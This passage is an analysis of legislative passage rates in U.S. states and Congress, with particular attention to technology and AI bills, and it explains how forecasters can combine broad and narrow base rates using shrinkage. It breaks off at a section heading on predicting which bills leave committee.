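Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) counts 15,951 laws from 130,120 bills, a passage rate of 12%. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) puts the average at about 20%, FiscalNote's *2024 State Sessions Recap* (2024) at 26%, and Stowe and Xu at 28%.

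Much of the disagreement comes from weighting. An average of state rates gives Colorado's 730 bills as much weight as New York's thousands, while dividing all laws by all bills gives more weight to legislatures with more bills. In Van Erven's figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average rate is about 28% and the median is 19.5%, but the jurisdictions together enacted only 16% of their bills. Stowe and Xu's 28% is also an average of rates. Their totals, nearly 29,000 laws from 135,500 bills, give 21%.

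Cut-off dates and carryover explain more of the difference. Quorum stopped counting on June 30, when several legislatures were still meeting and governors still had bills to sign, and it left out bills carried over from the year before. LexisNexis used whole two-year sessions, which give each bill more time to pass. An early count can be misleading, as in New Jersey. Van Erven lists it among the states where bills get one year, with 2.9% enacted, but its legislative session runs for two years from January 2026, and the 2.9% covers less than eight of those 24 months.

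Resolutions complicate counts of enacted bills in the states, as they do in Congress. Stowe and Xu count more than 3,200 enacted bills in Texas in 2025, while Quorum counts 1,205 and van Erven, who excludes resolutions, counts 1,206. The larger figure almost certainly includes resolutions. Stowe and Xu's national total exceeds Quorum's by 13,000 laws, and Texas accounts for about 2,000 of that difference.

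The denominator can be just as uncertain. Van Erven counts 777 Montana laws in 2025 and gives the state's rate as 48.9% in one place and 51.3% in another. The Montana Legislature's *Analysis of Bills Data in LAWS* counts 1,516 bills, which gives the 51.3% rate. Including resolutions raises the count to 1,759 and would lower the rate to 44.2%.

### What makes the rates differ

A legislature with a low passage rate can still pass many laws. The bills in the table produced 6.7 laws per legislator in both New York, which has 213 legislators, and Texas, which has 181, compared with 4.4 in Colorado, which has 100. The states differ much more in how many bills were introduced, with about 75 per legislator in New York, 40 in Texas and 6 in Colorado.

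Colorado generally limits each member to five bills a year. California's limit is 35 per member over two years, and New York's rules allow far more. A limit forces legislators to drop their weakest ideas before introduction, so those ideas never count as failed bills. Many ideas in Montana are also dropped before introduction. Its legislators and committees requested 4,258 bill drafts for the 2025 session, but members introduced only 1,759 bills and resolutions. The session produced 777 laws, equal to about half of the bills introduced but only 18% of the drafts requested.

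LexisNexis finds that states with short sessions, such as Utah (45 days), tend to pass a larger share of their bills. But California meets for most of the year and also has a high rate. Party control is also only loosely related to passage rates. Stowe and Xu report an average rate of 36.4% in states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, 19.8% where Democrats did, and 18.6% under divided government. But Democratic Colorado had the highest rate of all, and several of the Democratic states have very large numbers of bills. A state's own rate already reflects these differences, so adjusting it for party would count them twice.

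How much a forecaster can learn from a bill clearing each stage depends partly on committee rules. In Massachusetts, according to LexisNexis, nearly every bill leaves its first committee, some with a recommendation that it not pass, and few then get a favorable floor vote. A favorable report there barely changes a bill's log-odds of passing, because bills that fail receive one almost as often as bills that pass.

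Minnesota's rate is low largely because its legislature makes policy through omnibus bills. Committee chairs combine many members' proposals into one large bill on taxes, education or health, and the original bills stay in committee under their own numbers. Companion bills lower the rate further. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of Minnesota's 78 laws each absorbed 40 other bills. Counting those bills as successes would raise the success rate from 1.1% to 6.9%. For a Minnesota bill, the forecaster should ask which omnibus bill might include it and whether the chair wants it there.

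States' passage rates change little from session to session. LexisNexis reports that passage patterns varied by less than 2% over four two-year sessions, and FiscalNote put Colorado's rate at 74% in both 2024 and 2025. A state's own record is therefore a good starting point, provided the forecaster compares regular sessions only with other regular sessions. Governors or legislators call special sessions for particular purposes, and 47% of the bills in those sessions passed in 2025.

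### A calculation from Washington's official table

Many legislatures publish their own totals, which avoid most of these problems. The Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025) lists bills separately from resolutions. Members introduced 1,905 bills in the 2025 session and the two chambers passed 423. The governor vetoed one, leaving 422 laws. The chance of enactment is the chance of passing the legislature multiplied by the chance that a passed bill survives the governor:

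$$P(\text{law}) = \frac{423}{1{,}905}\times\frac{422}{423} = 0.2220\times 0.9976 = 0.2215$$

A newly introduced bill had a 22% chance of becoming law, and a bill that had passed both chambers had a 99.8% chance. The governor struck parts of nine bills, which the table still counts as enacted. Only 413 bills, or 21.7%, became law in full.

In the table, 23.1% of Senate bills became law, compared with 21.5% of House bills. The governor vetoed none of the 189 Senate bills, but a forecaster who therefore gave Senate bills a zero chance of a veto would risk an infinite log loss. Combining the chambers and using one veto in 423 is safer, as is using a slightly higher rate, since Governor Bob Ferguson had been in office only since January.

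Washington carries over unpassed bills, so the 1,482 that hadn't passed by the end of the session could still pass in 2026. The 22% is therefore the chance of enactment in the first year and a minimum for the two years together. For the same bills, Van Erven counts 406 laws from 2,776 introductions, or 14.6%. That is fewer laws than the legislature had already recorded a year earlier, so the official table is the better source.

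### California

*Summary of California Bills Per Session and Actions Taken* (Micheli, 2025) gives yearly counts showing that 33% of bills became law in 2023 and 47% in 2024. The 2024 figure is too high to use as a new bill's chance of passing, because some of that year's laws were introduced in 2023. Adding the counts for both years gives a rate for the whole session.

| Stage, 2023–2024 session | Bills | Share of the previous stage | Share of all bills |
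|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 4,821 | | |
| Passed the first chamber | 3,191 | 66% | 66% |
| Reached the governor | 2,252 | 71% | 47% |
| Became law | 1,907 | 85% | 40% |

Of the 7,218 bills that members introduced from 2023 to 2025, only three lost a floor vote in their first chamber. A bill may fail earlier, in a policy committee, which considers its substance. If it passes that committee and would cost the state money, it goes to the chamber's Appropriations Committee, which may place it on the suspense file.

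The suspense file is a list of costly bills that an appropriations committee sets aside and decides together at one hearing, without testimony. The cost threshold is $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly, according to *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA). Each committee holds one main hearing in May for its own chamber's bills and another in August for the other chamber's. *Legislative Update* (2026), from the California State Association of Counties (CSAC), notes that many people see the process as a way to set priorities as well as control costs. Either committee can also amend a bill without its author's consent.

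| Hearings in both chambers | Bills | Share held |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 830 | about one-third |
| May 2025 | 1,098 | 32% |
| May 2026 | 978 | about one-quarter |
| August 2026 | 854 | about one-quarter |

The 2024 figures come from CalMatters, a California news organization, and the 2025 figures come from Micheli's *California Legislative House of Origin Suspense File Details* (2025). For May 2026, the number of bills comes from RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026), and the share held comes from CalMatters. Both figures for August 2026 come from CSAC.

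In May 2025 the committees held 353 bills, equal to 41% of the 861 that failed to leave their first chamber that year. Some of the 353 could still move the following January. The Assembly committee released 68% of bills by Democratic authors and 48% of those by Republicans.

A costly bill usually has to get through both hearings. If an Assembly Democrat's bill has a 68% chance of passing the May hearing, a 75% chance of passing the August hearing and an 87% chance of getting past the governor, multiplying these gives a 44% chance of becoming law, assuming nothing else stops it. The true chance could be higher, since a bill that survives in May is probably stronger than the average bill in August, or lower, since policy committees in the second chamber also stop bills.

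A committee may narrow a bill considerably before releasing it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1059, on an employment training panel's records, only with amendments limiting it to electronic recordkeeping and training standards (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). Szigeti (2026) reports in *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* that SB 951, which would require notice when automation ends hiring for a job, advanced with amendments limiting it to establishments of 75 or more people. The Senate committee held AB 2545, which proposed a study of AI's effect on workers, so even a bill that only calls for a study can be held if the study costs money.

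Micheli's *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed 14% of the bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025. The yearly rate ranged from 8% in 2021 to 16.5% in 2019. In 2026 it was 10.3%, with 120 vetoes and 1,040 signatures. Those counts cover one year, although Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) presents them as totals for a term. Adding these 1,160 bills to Micheli's 6,641 for the earlier years gives 7,801, which nearly matches the total of 7,803 since 2019 in the Governor of California's *At the top of the Golden Gate Bridge* (2026).

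Bills that reach the governor late in the session are more likely to be vetoed. CalMatters (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on after the 2024 legislature adjourned, or about 18%. He vetoed 189 bills that year in total, so he had vetoed about six of the 200 or so he acted on earlier. The party gap from the suspense file doesn't continue at the governor's desk. Percentages in Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025) imply that Newsom vetoed about 19% of Republican bills and 17% of Democratic bills in 2024, and 8% and 15% in 2025. A forecaster should apply the party adjustment at the committee stage and drop it afterwards.

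Past veto messages can also help. According to CalMatters, Newsom used nearly identical language in 2025 to reject four bills by Senator Anna Caballero, including a sales tax exemption for hydrogen fuel and tax credits for medical equipment, and signed ten of her others. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the long-run average veto rate is a better starting point for a new governor than Newsom's last year. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives a 42-year average of 17.4%, ranging from just over 1% under Jerry Brown to 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger. The legislature has not overridden a veto since 1979, so a veto is effectively final.

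### New York

Published rates for New York vary more than California's. FiscalNote's 2024 recap reports over 2,300 enactments from about 7,300 new bills, which would be 32%. But 2024 was the second year of a session, when many laws come from bills introduced the year before, and the total probably includes resolutions. Stowe and Xu's figure for 2025 is 12%. Van Erven's 8.9% is better because it is based on a single group of bills and leaves out resolutions. It is still a minimum, since the governor normally acts until December on bills that the legislature passed by June.

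A New York bill starts in a policy committee. If it affects state finances, it usually goes next to the Assembly Ways and Means Committee or the Senate Finance Committee. Late in the session, many of the bills that reach the floor go through the Rules Committee, which the chamber's leader controls. Most failed bills never reach the floor, and bills that do are rarely voted down, so the leadership's decision to allow a vote matters more than the vote.

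In New York, passage by one chamber is weaker evidence that a bill will become law than it might seem. The Senate and the Assembly each often pass bills that the other never takes up. If that happens in the first year of the two-year session, the bill returns in January to the chamber that passed it and has to pass there again. Companion bills also make counts by bill number too low, as they do in Congress.

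The legislature sends passed bills to the governor over the rest of the year, often after discussing the timing with the governor's office, which leaves months for negotiation. A New York governor can strike individual spending items but has to accept or reject other bills whole, so the two sides developed a way to change a bill that the legislature has already passed. The governor's staff and the sponsors agree on new wording. The governor then signs the original bill, usually with a memorandum recording the agreement, and early the next year the legislature passes a second bill that makes the changes. New Yorkers call these changes chapter amendments, because each new law is a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The RAISE Act, an AI safety law, went through this process.

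The amendments can make small corrections or rewrite the main duties in a law. The original text remains the law until the second bill passes. The legislature has no legal obligation to pass that bill, but it has good reason to keep its word to a governor who will be deciding on its other bills.

A veto rate alone describes the last stage poorly because it doesn't separate bills signed unchanged from bills signed with agreed amendments. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 30% chance of being signed unchanged, a 50% chance of being signed with agreed amendments, and a 20% chance of being vetoed. The bill has an 80% chance of becoming law but only a 30% chance of keeping the text that the legislature passed. A company planning how to comply should wait for the amendments, or at least for the memorandum.

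### Colorado

Bills in Colorado don't carry over from one 120-day session to the next, so a session's count is complete once the governor has acted. The state constitution has required a committee vote on every bill since voters approved GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") in 1988. A scheduled hearing is almost useless for forecasting in Colorado because every bill gets one, unlike a scheduled markup in Congress. The useful evidence is how the committee members vote, and a vote to "postpone indefinitely" kills the bill.

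Bills that need state money then go to an Appropriations Committee. These committees generally wait until the budget is settled, so a bill can spend weeks there without having lost support. On the floor, a bill needs approval at two separate readings, then repeats the process in the other chamber. A bill that reaches the governor becomes law, even without a signature, unless the governor vetoes it in time.

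The 74% rate is too high for a contested technology bill. State Representative Alex Valdez told Stowe and Xu that about 60% of Colorado's bills are clean-ups, revisions or updates, which usually pass, and that perhaps 100 a year "really carry the weight" and are more likely to fail. If 60% of the 730 bills in 2025 were routine and all of them passed, they would account for 438 of the 539 laws. The other 292 bills would then have produced 101 laws, a rate of 35%. Some routine bills do fail, so the rate for the 292 would be higher, but the 100 most disputed bills presumably did worse than the rest of that group. Valdez's figures are estimates, but 35% is still a more sensible starting point than 74% for a bill that industry opposes.

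### Texas

The Texas Legislature meets for 140 days in odd-numbered years. Quorum and van Erven report almost the same number of laws from 2025, but Quorum counts 9,014 introductions and van Erven counts 7,274, so the base rate is 13% using Quorum's count and 17% using van Erven's.

Most bills have to be filed within the first 60 days. A House bill that gets through its committee goes to the Calendars Committee, which schedules bills for the full House and can stop a bill by leaving it unscheduled. After about day 122, the House stops taking up most of its own bills for their main floor vote, so a bill too far down the calendar that evening dies even if a majority supports it. In the Senate, bringing a bill to the floor in the usual way takes the votes of five-ninths of the members present, or 18 of 31 when all attend. A bill that passes either chamber must then get through the other's committees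 and meet its deadlines in what remains of the 140-day session.

The calendar should therefore affect a Texas forecast more than a forecast for Congress, where a stalled bill may still pass in the final weeks. By mid-May, a Texas House bill that hasn't had its main floor vote has almost no chance of passing under its own number, though its text may still be added as an amendment to a Senate bill on the same subject.

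The Texas governor has 20 days after adjournment to act on bills that arrive at the end of the session, and a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. The legislature cannot call itself back to override a veto, so a veto issued during those 20 days is final in practice. Bills also do not carry over to the next session. A sponsor whose bill failed in June 2025 has to file a new one for the session that opens in January 2027, unless the governor calls a special session and puts the subject on its agenda.

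## Narrowing the base rate to technology and AI bills

From January 2015 to 2026, members of Congress introduced 558 bills with titles about AI, and 14 (2.5%) became law. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* by searching the government's status records of 82,967 bills across six Congresses. They did this as part of building PolicyCast, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict what happens to AI policies.

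The rate for all bills over the same period was similar, at 2.2% (roughly 1,800 laws from 82,967 bills). At that rate, 558 bills would produce 12 laws. The two extra AI laws could easily be due to chance, so the count is not evidence that AI bills do better or worse than others.

Le and colleagues don't list the 14, and a search by title can miscount AI laws. It would correctly count the AI Training Act of 2022, which requires training for federal employees who buy AI, because that act became law under its own number. But the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. Government records list the titles of acts inside a larger law, so a search could count the defense act as an AI law and the original AI bill as a failure. It could also miss the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law on intimate images, because its full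 title mentions deepfakes but not AI.

Neither the training act nor the research act regulates companies that develop AI. *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a presentation by the law firm FKKS, describes the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a notable exception among dozens of federal AI bills that did not become law. The 2.5% base rate is probably too high for a bill that would impose duties on AI developers.

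### Technology bills in Congress since 1998

Congress has a longer record on privacy, online platforms and computer chips. The table lists some of the best-known measures.

| Measure | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Limits on collecting data from children under 13 | Became law inside a spending act |
| FOSTA (2018) | Liability for websites that facilitate sex trafficking | Became law on its own, 388–25 in the House and 97–2 in the Senate |
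| National AI Initiative Act (2021) | Coordination of federal AI research | Became law inside the defense act |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | About $52 billion for the chip industry | Became law by replacing the text of a House spending bill |
| TikTok divestiture law (2024) | Sale or ban of TikTok | Passed the House 352–65, then became law inside a foreign aid package |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Removal of intimate images posted without consent | Became law on its own, 409–2 in the House |
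| EARN IT Act (2020 and 2022) | Platform liability for child sexual abuse material | Unanimous approval in a Senate committee, no floor vote |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | National consumer privacy rules | 53–2 in a House committee, no floor vote |
| Open App Markets Act (2022) | Limits on Apple's and Google's control of app stores | 20–2 in a Senate committee, no floor vote |
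| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Duty on platforms to protect minors | 91–3 in the Senate, no House floor vote |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Priority for US buyers of advanced chips | Part of the Senate's defense bill, but not of the final law |

Four of the six laws reached the president under another bill's number. The other two, FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed on their own, and each dealt with one kind of sexual exploitation that almost no member of Congress would defend. The CHIPS Act offered money to companies and states, and its supporters presented it, like the TikTok law, as a security measure against China.

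A narrow subject, a security argument or a place in a larger bill doesn't guarantee success. The EARN IT Act was about as narrow as FOSTA, but it didn't become law. Critics argued that it would discourage companies from encrypting messages. The GAIN AI Act had a security argument and was included in the Senate's defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version after Nvidia and White House officials opposed it.

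The privacy bill cleared committee 53–2, but two or three people with control over the schedule were enough to stop it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and California officials objected that it would override their state's law, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, withheld support. The table includes only famous cases, so forecasters can't use it to calculate a passage rate, but they can use it to identify things to check, such as whether a bill has a vehicle and whether anyone who controls the floor objects to it.

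### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Kids Online Safety Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) are useful to compare because both deal with online harm, had sponsors from each party, and passed the Senate easily in 2024.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The bill makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it that December without objection. Congressional leaders then added it to that month's stopgap spending bill, but left it out of the shorter version that passed. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February and the House in April, and President Trump signed it in May after a public campaign by Melania Trump. Civil liberties groups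 warned that the deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material, but large platforms, including Meta, supported the bill. The removal requirement took effect in May 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced KOSA in 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Opponents argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued, and some House Republican leaders shared this concern. The Senate voted 91–3 for the bill in July 2024. A House committee then approved a modified version, but the bill died when the Congress ended.

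The same disagreement returned in 2026. In June a House committee revised its version, which Blumenthal called "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). A week later the House voted 267–117 to pass a package of child safety bills without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA itself (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Congress still had not agreed on the competing bills by October (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026), and in mid-November senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

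The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove a particular image after a request, and compliance is fairly easy to check. KOSA would have regulators decide whether a platform had done enough about harms that its design might cause. That gave legislators more to argue about, and each chamber settled the argument differently.

KOSA also shows how base rates by stage can be misapplied. Between 82% and 90% of House-passed bills that clear a Senate committee become law, but those figures don't apply to KOSA because the committee didn't approve the House's bill. In August 2026 it approved the Senate's own bill, which contained the provision that the House had removed. The unanimous vote was evidence of support in the Senate, but it didn't make a compromise with the House any easier.

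### AI bills in the states

State legislatures have enacted many more AI laws than Congress. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives totals for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, the number of bills comes from Engine, and the number of laws comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

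| Year | AI bills introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2026 | more than 1,500 | 109 by July 1 | about 7% so far |

States enacted about 16% of all their bills in the most recent national count, so AI bills passed at about the same rate as other bills in 2024 and at a somewhat lower rate in 2025. In states with carryover, some of the 2025 bills could still pass in 2026.

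Another reason the 2025 rate is too low is that MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately when members introduce them but as one law when they pass. The effect is probably small. Removing 100 duplicates would raise the rate from 11.9% to 13.0%.

The 7% for 2026 is based on a partial count. By July 1, 2025, Babwah Brennen had counted 121 AI laws, and the total for that year reached 159. If 2026 follows the same pattern, its total will rise from 109 laws to about 143, or between 9% and 10% of the bills. California accounts for some of the later laws. It enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to a trade association's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Fewer states are passing AI laws while federal officials press them not to. By July 2026, 29 states had passed one, compared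 with 39 a year earlier.

AI bills, like other bills, pass at different rates in different states, but a state's general rate can be a poor guide to its rate for AI bills. Colorado enacts around 70% of all its bills, but CAID, which tracks state AI bills, counts more than 108 AI bills there since 2021 and only 13 "core" AI laws, a rate of about 12%. The gap may be smaller, since "core" probably leaves out minor AI laws. In Texas the difference runs the other way. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, found that Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills on the five most common AI subjects in 2025, compared with 13–17% of Texas bills in general. New York passed few of its 76 bills on those subjects.

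### Why trackers disagree

Every one of these rates depends on what someone decided to call an AI bill. The table compares four counts for 2025.

| Tracker | Bills | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| Brookings | 386 | 65–86 (estimate) | 17–22% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 17 | 8% |

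MultiState's definition is broad, covering self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education. Its figures also need checking, since MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes 136 laws from 1,136 bills as 10% when the correct figure is 12%.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, covers bills that would affect companies. It leaves out bills on criminal law, elections, housing and education, as well as bills that mention AI only in passing. The report lists 20 bills as enacted, but Gluck and colleagues note in a supplement that governors had signed only 11 of them. The other nine were awaiting a decision in California or New York. Six of those later became law and Governor Newsom vetoed three, including the LEAD for Kids Act on children's chatbots, making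 the final count 17 of 210 bills, or 8.1%.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Brookings figures, sorts 386 bills into three themes. By October 20, 2025, 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance had passed (38.6%), as had 15.5% of the bills on transparency and trust, the largest theme. Bills on protecting individuals had the lowest passage rate. If each bill belongs to only one theme, between 65 and 86 of the 386 bills must have passed.

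Of the 114 governance bills, 64 were still active, 44 had passed and 6 had failed. Leaving out the active bills would give a passage rate of 88%, which is far too high because most bills that are going to fail stay active until the session ends. Counting all 114 gives a minimum passage rate.

Counts can differ even when they come from the same list of bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025. Gluck and colleagues sorted the conference's list and found that 295 bills put obligations on industry. A law firm's tracker, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), leaves out deepfakes, government use, insurance and education. A forecaster should count bills and enacted laws from the same tracker, and check that the bill being forecast would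 have met its criteria.

### Passage rates by subject

Deepfakes account for more AI laws than any other subject, with 67 of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025 (47%). That is a share of enacted laws, and calculating a passage rate would require the number of deepfake bills introduced. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa give a partial figure for Texas, where 5 of 19 bills on child safety and biometrics, a group that includes deepfakes, passed. Many deepfake laws extend an existing crime to a new tool, which gives companies little reason to object. Denford and colleagues write that in an earlier analysis they found no enacted laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. A forecaster should not use that finding as a base rate, because it is hard to reconcile with MultiState's 67.

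Another 28 of MultiState's laws imposed duties on companies that develop or use AI. Gluck and colleagues found that about 30% of the bills on the National Conference of State Legislatures' list would have done so. If the same share holds for MultiState's 1,208 bills, about 364 of them proposed duties for companies, and 7.7% of those became law. The rate for all other AI bills would be 13.7%. The 7.7% combines data from two trackers, but it is close to the Future of Privacy Forum's 8.1%, so about 8% is a reasonable starting point for a state bill that would regulate AI companies.

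Published rates for narrower subjects are less reliable. Gluck and colleagues report that 15% of bills on particular uses of AI became law, as did 24% of those on particular technologies and 26% of those on liability. Applying these rates to the roughly 160 bills in their data that regulate industry gives 31 laws, but the full dataset has only 20, even before subtracting vetoed bills. The total is too high because some bills are counted more than once, such as Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, which appears under all three headings.

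**Government use.** Bills about how agencies use and oversee AI tend to do well (38.6% in the Brookings data). They are one reason Republican bills succeed more often. In the Future of Privacy Forum's data, Republicans sponsored 25% of the AI bills and 41% of those that passed, so a Republican bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democratic one. But 43% of Republican bills concerned government oversight, compared with 27% of Democratic bills, and Republicans also introduced their bills in different states. The sponsor's party may add little to a forecast that already accounts for subject and state.

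**High-risk systems.** These bills regulate AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Gluck and colleagues counted about 24 in 2025. Two passed, in Connecticut and Utah, and both amended existing laws. MultiState found about a dozen broader bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, none of which became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. In May 2026, before Colorado's 2024 law had taken effect, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notices and disclosures.

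Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026, and 14 became law, according to Babwah Brennen. Six were enacted in states with Democratic governors and legislatures, and eight in states with Republican ones. In 2025 only five states enacted laws specifically on chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

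The number of chatbot bills kept changing during the year. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 in 34 states, and a November version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) gives nearly 126 in 37 states. Dividing July's 14 laws by November's 126 bills gives 11%, but omits the laws California and other states enacted after July. The bills also vary in substance. Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a serious felony to train AI to provide emotional support, among other things, while Engine says the state's SB 1700 commissions a study. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, an advocacy group's tracker, lists SB 1700 as a law that protects minors from extreme harms.

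**Frontier models.** Bills on the most advanced AI systems made up 2.9% of the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 list, which is six or seven bills. Two became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires outside audits. Two out of seven is 29%, the highest rate for any kind of bill that regulates AI companies, but it is based on the fewest bills.

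### Choosing a broad or a narrow class

A forecaster in early 2026 could choose from several base rates for a new frontier-model bill in New York. About 9% of all New York bills become law, as do 12% of AI bills across the states, 8% of bills that regulate AI companies, and 29% of frontier-model bills. A class containing only the RAISE Act, which became law, would give a base rate of 100%.

A narrow class resembles the bill more closely, but one more law or veto can change its rate sharply. If Governor Kathy Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, the rate for frontier-model bills would have been 14% instead of 29%. A broad class has a steadier rate because it includes more cases, but most of them may have little to do with the bill. The 12% rate for AI bills is stable, but the laws behind it are largely about deepfakes and are almost no help in forecasting frontier-model bills.

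The choice of class also leaves room for wishful thinking. A group raising money to support the bill could cite the 29%, and a company that wanted its clients to ignore the bill could cite the 9%. It helps to choose the class before looking up its rate, and to define it only by features with an obvious connection to passage, such as the state and whether the bill regulates companies. Denford and colleagues tried other features and found, for example, that AI bills fail more often in richer and better-educated states. A state's own passage rate already reflects these differences, as it does party control.

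### Combining the two with shrinkage

Forecasters don't have to pick one class. They can start from the rate in the broad class and move toward the rate in the narrow class as it gains more cases, which statisticians call shrinkage. If $k$ of the $n$ bills in the narrow class became law and the broader rate is $p_0$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m\,p_0 + k}{m + n}$$

The weight $m$ is the number of imaginary past bills, passing at the broader rate, that the forecaster adds to the real count. With $m = 50$ and $p_0 = 8\%$, the forecaster adds 50 imaginary bills, 4 of which became law. The narrow class then makes up $n/(m+n)$ of the estimate, so a class of 50 real bills would count for half.

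The table uses 8%, the approximate rate for bills that regulate AI companies, and three values of $m$.

| Kind of bill | Laws and bills | Raw rate | $m = 10$ | $m = 50$ | $m = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, first half of 2026 | 14 of 100 | 14% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Frontier models, 2025 | 2 of 7 | 29% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination, 2025 | 0 of 12 | 0% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.5% |

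With $m = 10$, the chatbot estimate is (10 × 0.08 + 14)/(10 + 100) = 14.8/110, or 13.5%, and the frontier-model estimate is (0.8 + 2)/17, or 16.5%. Raising $m$ from 10 to 50 changes the chatbot estimate little but lowers the frontier estimate by more than a third, to below the chatbot estimate.

The evidence for a passage rate above 8% is stronger for chatbot bills than for frontier-model bills, even though the chatbot bills' raw rate is half as high. If both kinds passed 8% of the time, two or more laws from seven frontier-model bills would happen by luck about 10% of the time, and fourteen or more laws from 100 chatbot bills only about 3% of the time.

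The right $m$ depends on how much true passage rates differ between subjects. If those rates have a standard deviation of $s$ around $p_0$, a common statistical model (the beta distribution) gives

$$m = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{s^2} - 1$$

With $p_0$ at 8%, a standard deviation of 8 percentage points gives an $m$ of about 10, 4 points gives about 45, and 2 points gives about 180. A forecaster who thinks the subject matters a lot should therefore choose a small $m$. The raw rates in the table range from 0% to 29%, which suggests a large spread, though some of that range is due to luck. A value between 10 and 50 seems reasonable for AI bills. Frontier-model bills would then have a starting probability of 10–17%.

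Later bills can test the choice of $m$. Babwah Brennen reports that a handful of states introduced frontier-model bills like California's and New York's in 2026, and Illinois enacted one. If a handful means five, the enactment rate is 20%, closest to the estimate with $m = 10$. One law is too little evidence to settle on a value, so a better test would be to score several values of $m$ by log loss on a full year of AI bills.

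The formula treats each bill as a separate case, which overstates the evidence from chatbot bills. Legislators copy each other's bills, several bills on one subject may compete in the same state, and passing one often ends the need for the rest. Chatbot bills were introduced in roughly 34 to 37 states, and 14 of those states, or about 40%, had enacted one by July 2026. For an advocate who wants any chatbot law in a particular state, a reasonable starting estimate is near 40%, while for a company watching one bill it is near 13%.

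Shrinkage also keeps a forecast above zero when a class has no successes. None of the 12 broad algorithmic discrimination bills in 2025 became law, but the formula still gives the next one a chance of 3.6% or more. New York's Senate passed such a bill, S 1169, in June 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. A forecaster who had started from 0% could not have raised the estimate, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and adding evidence leaves them there.

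## Using statistical models and AI systems to predict a bill's fate

Shrinkage combines two reference classes, but every bill belongs to many more, based on its committee, subject, sponsor's party, number of cosponsors and text, which may run to thousands of words. Almost no past bill matches a new one on all of these. A statistical model estimates from past bills how much each feature matters, then adds up the evidence for the new bill.

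### Predicting which bills leave committee

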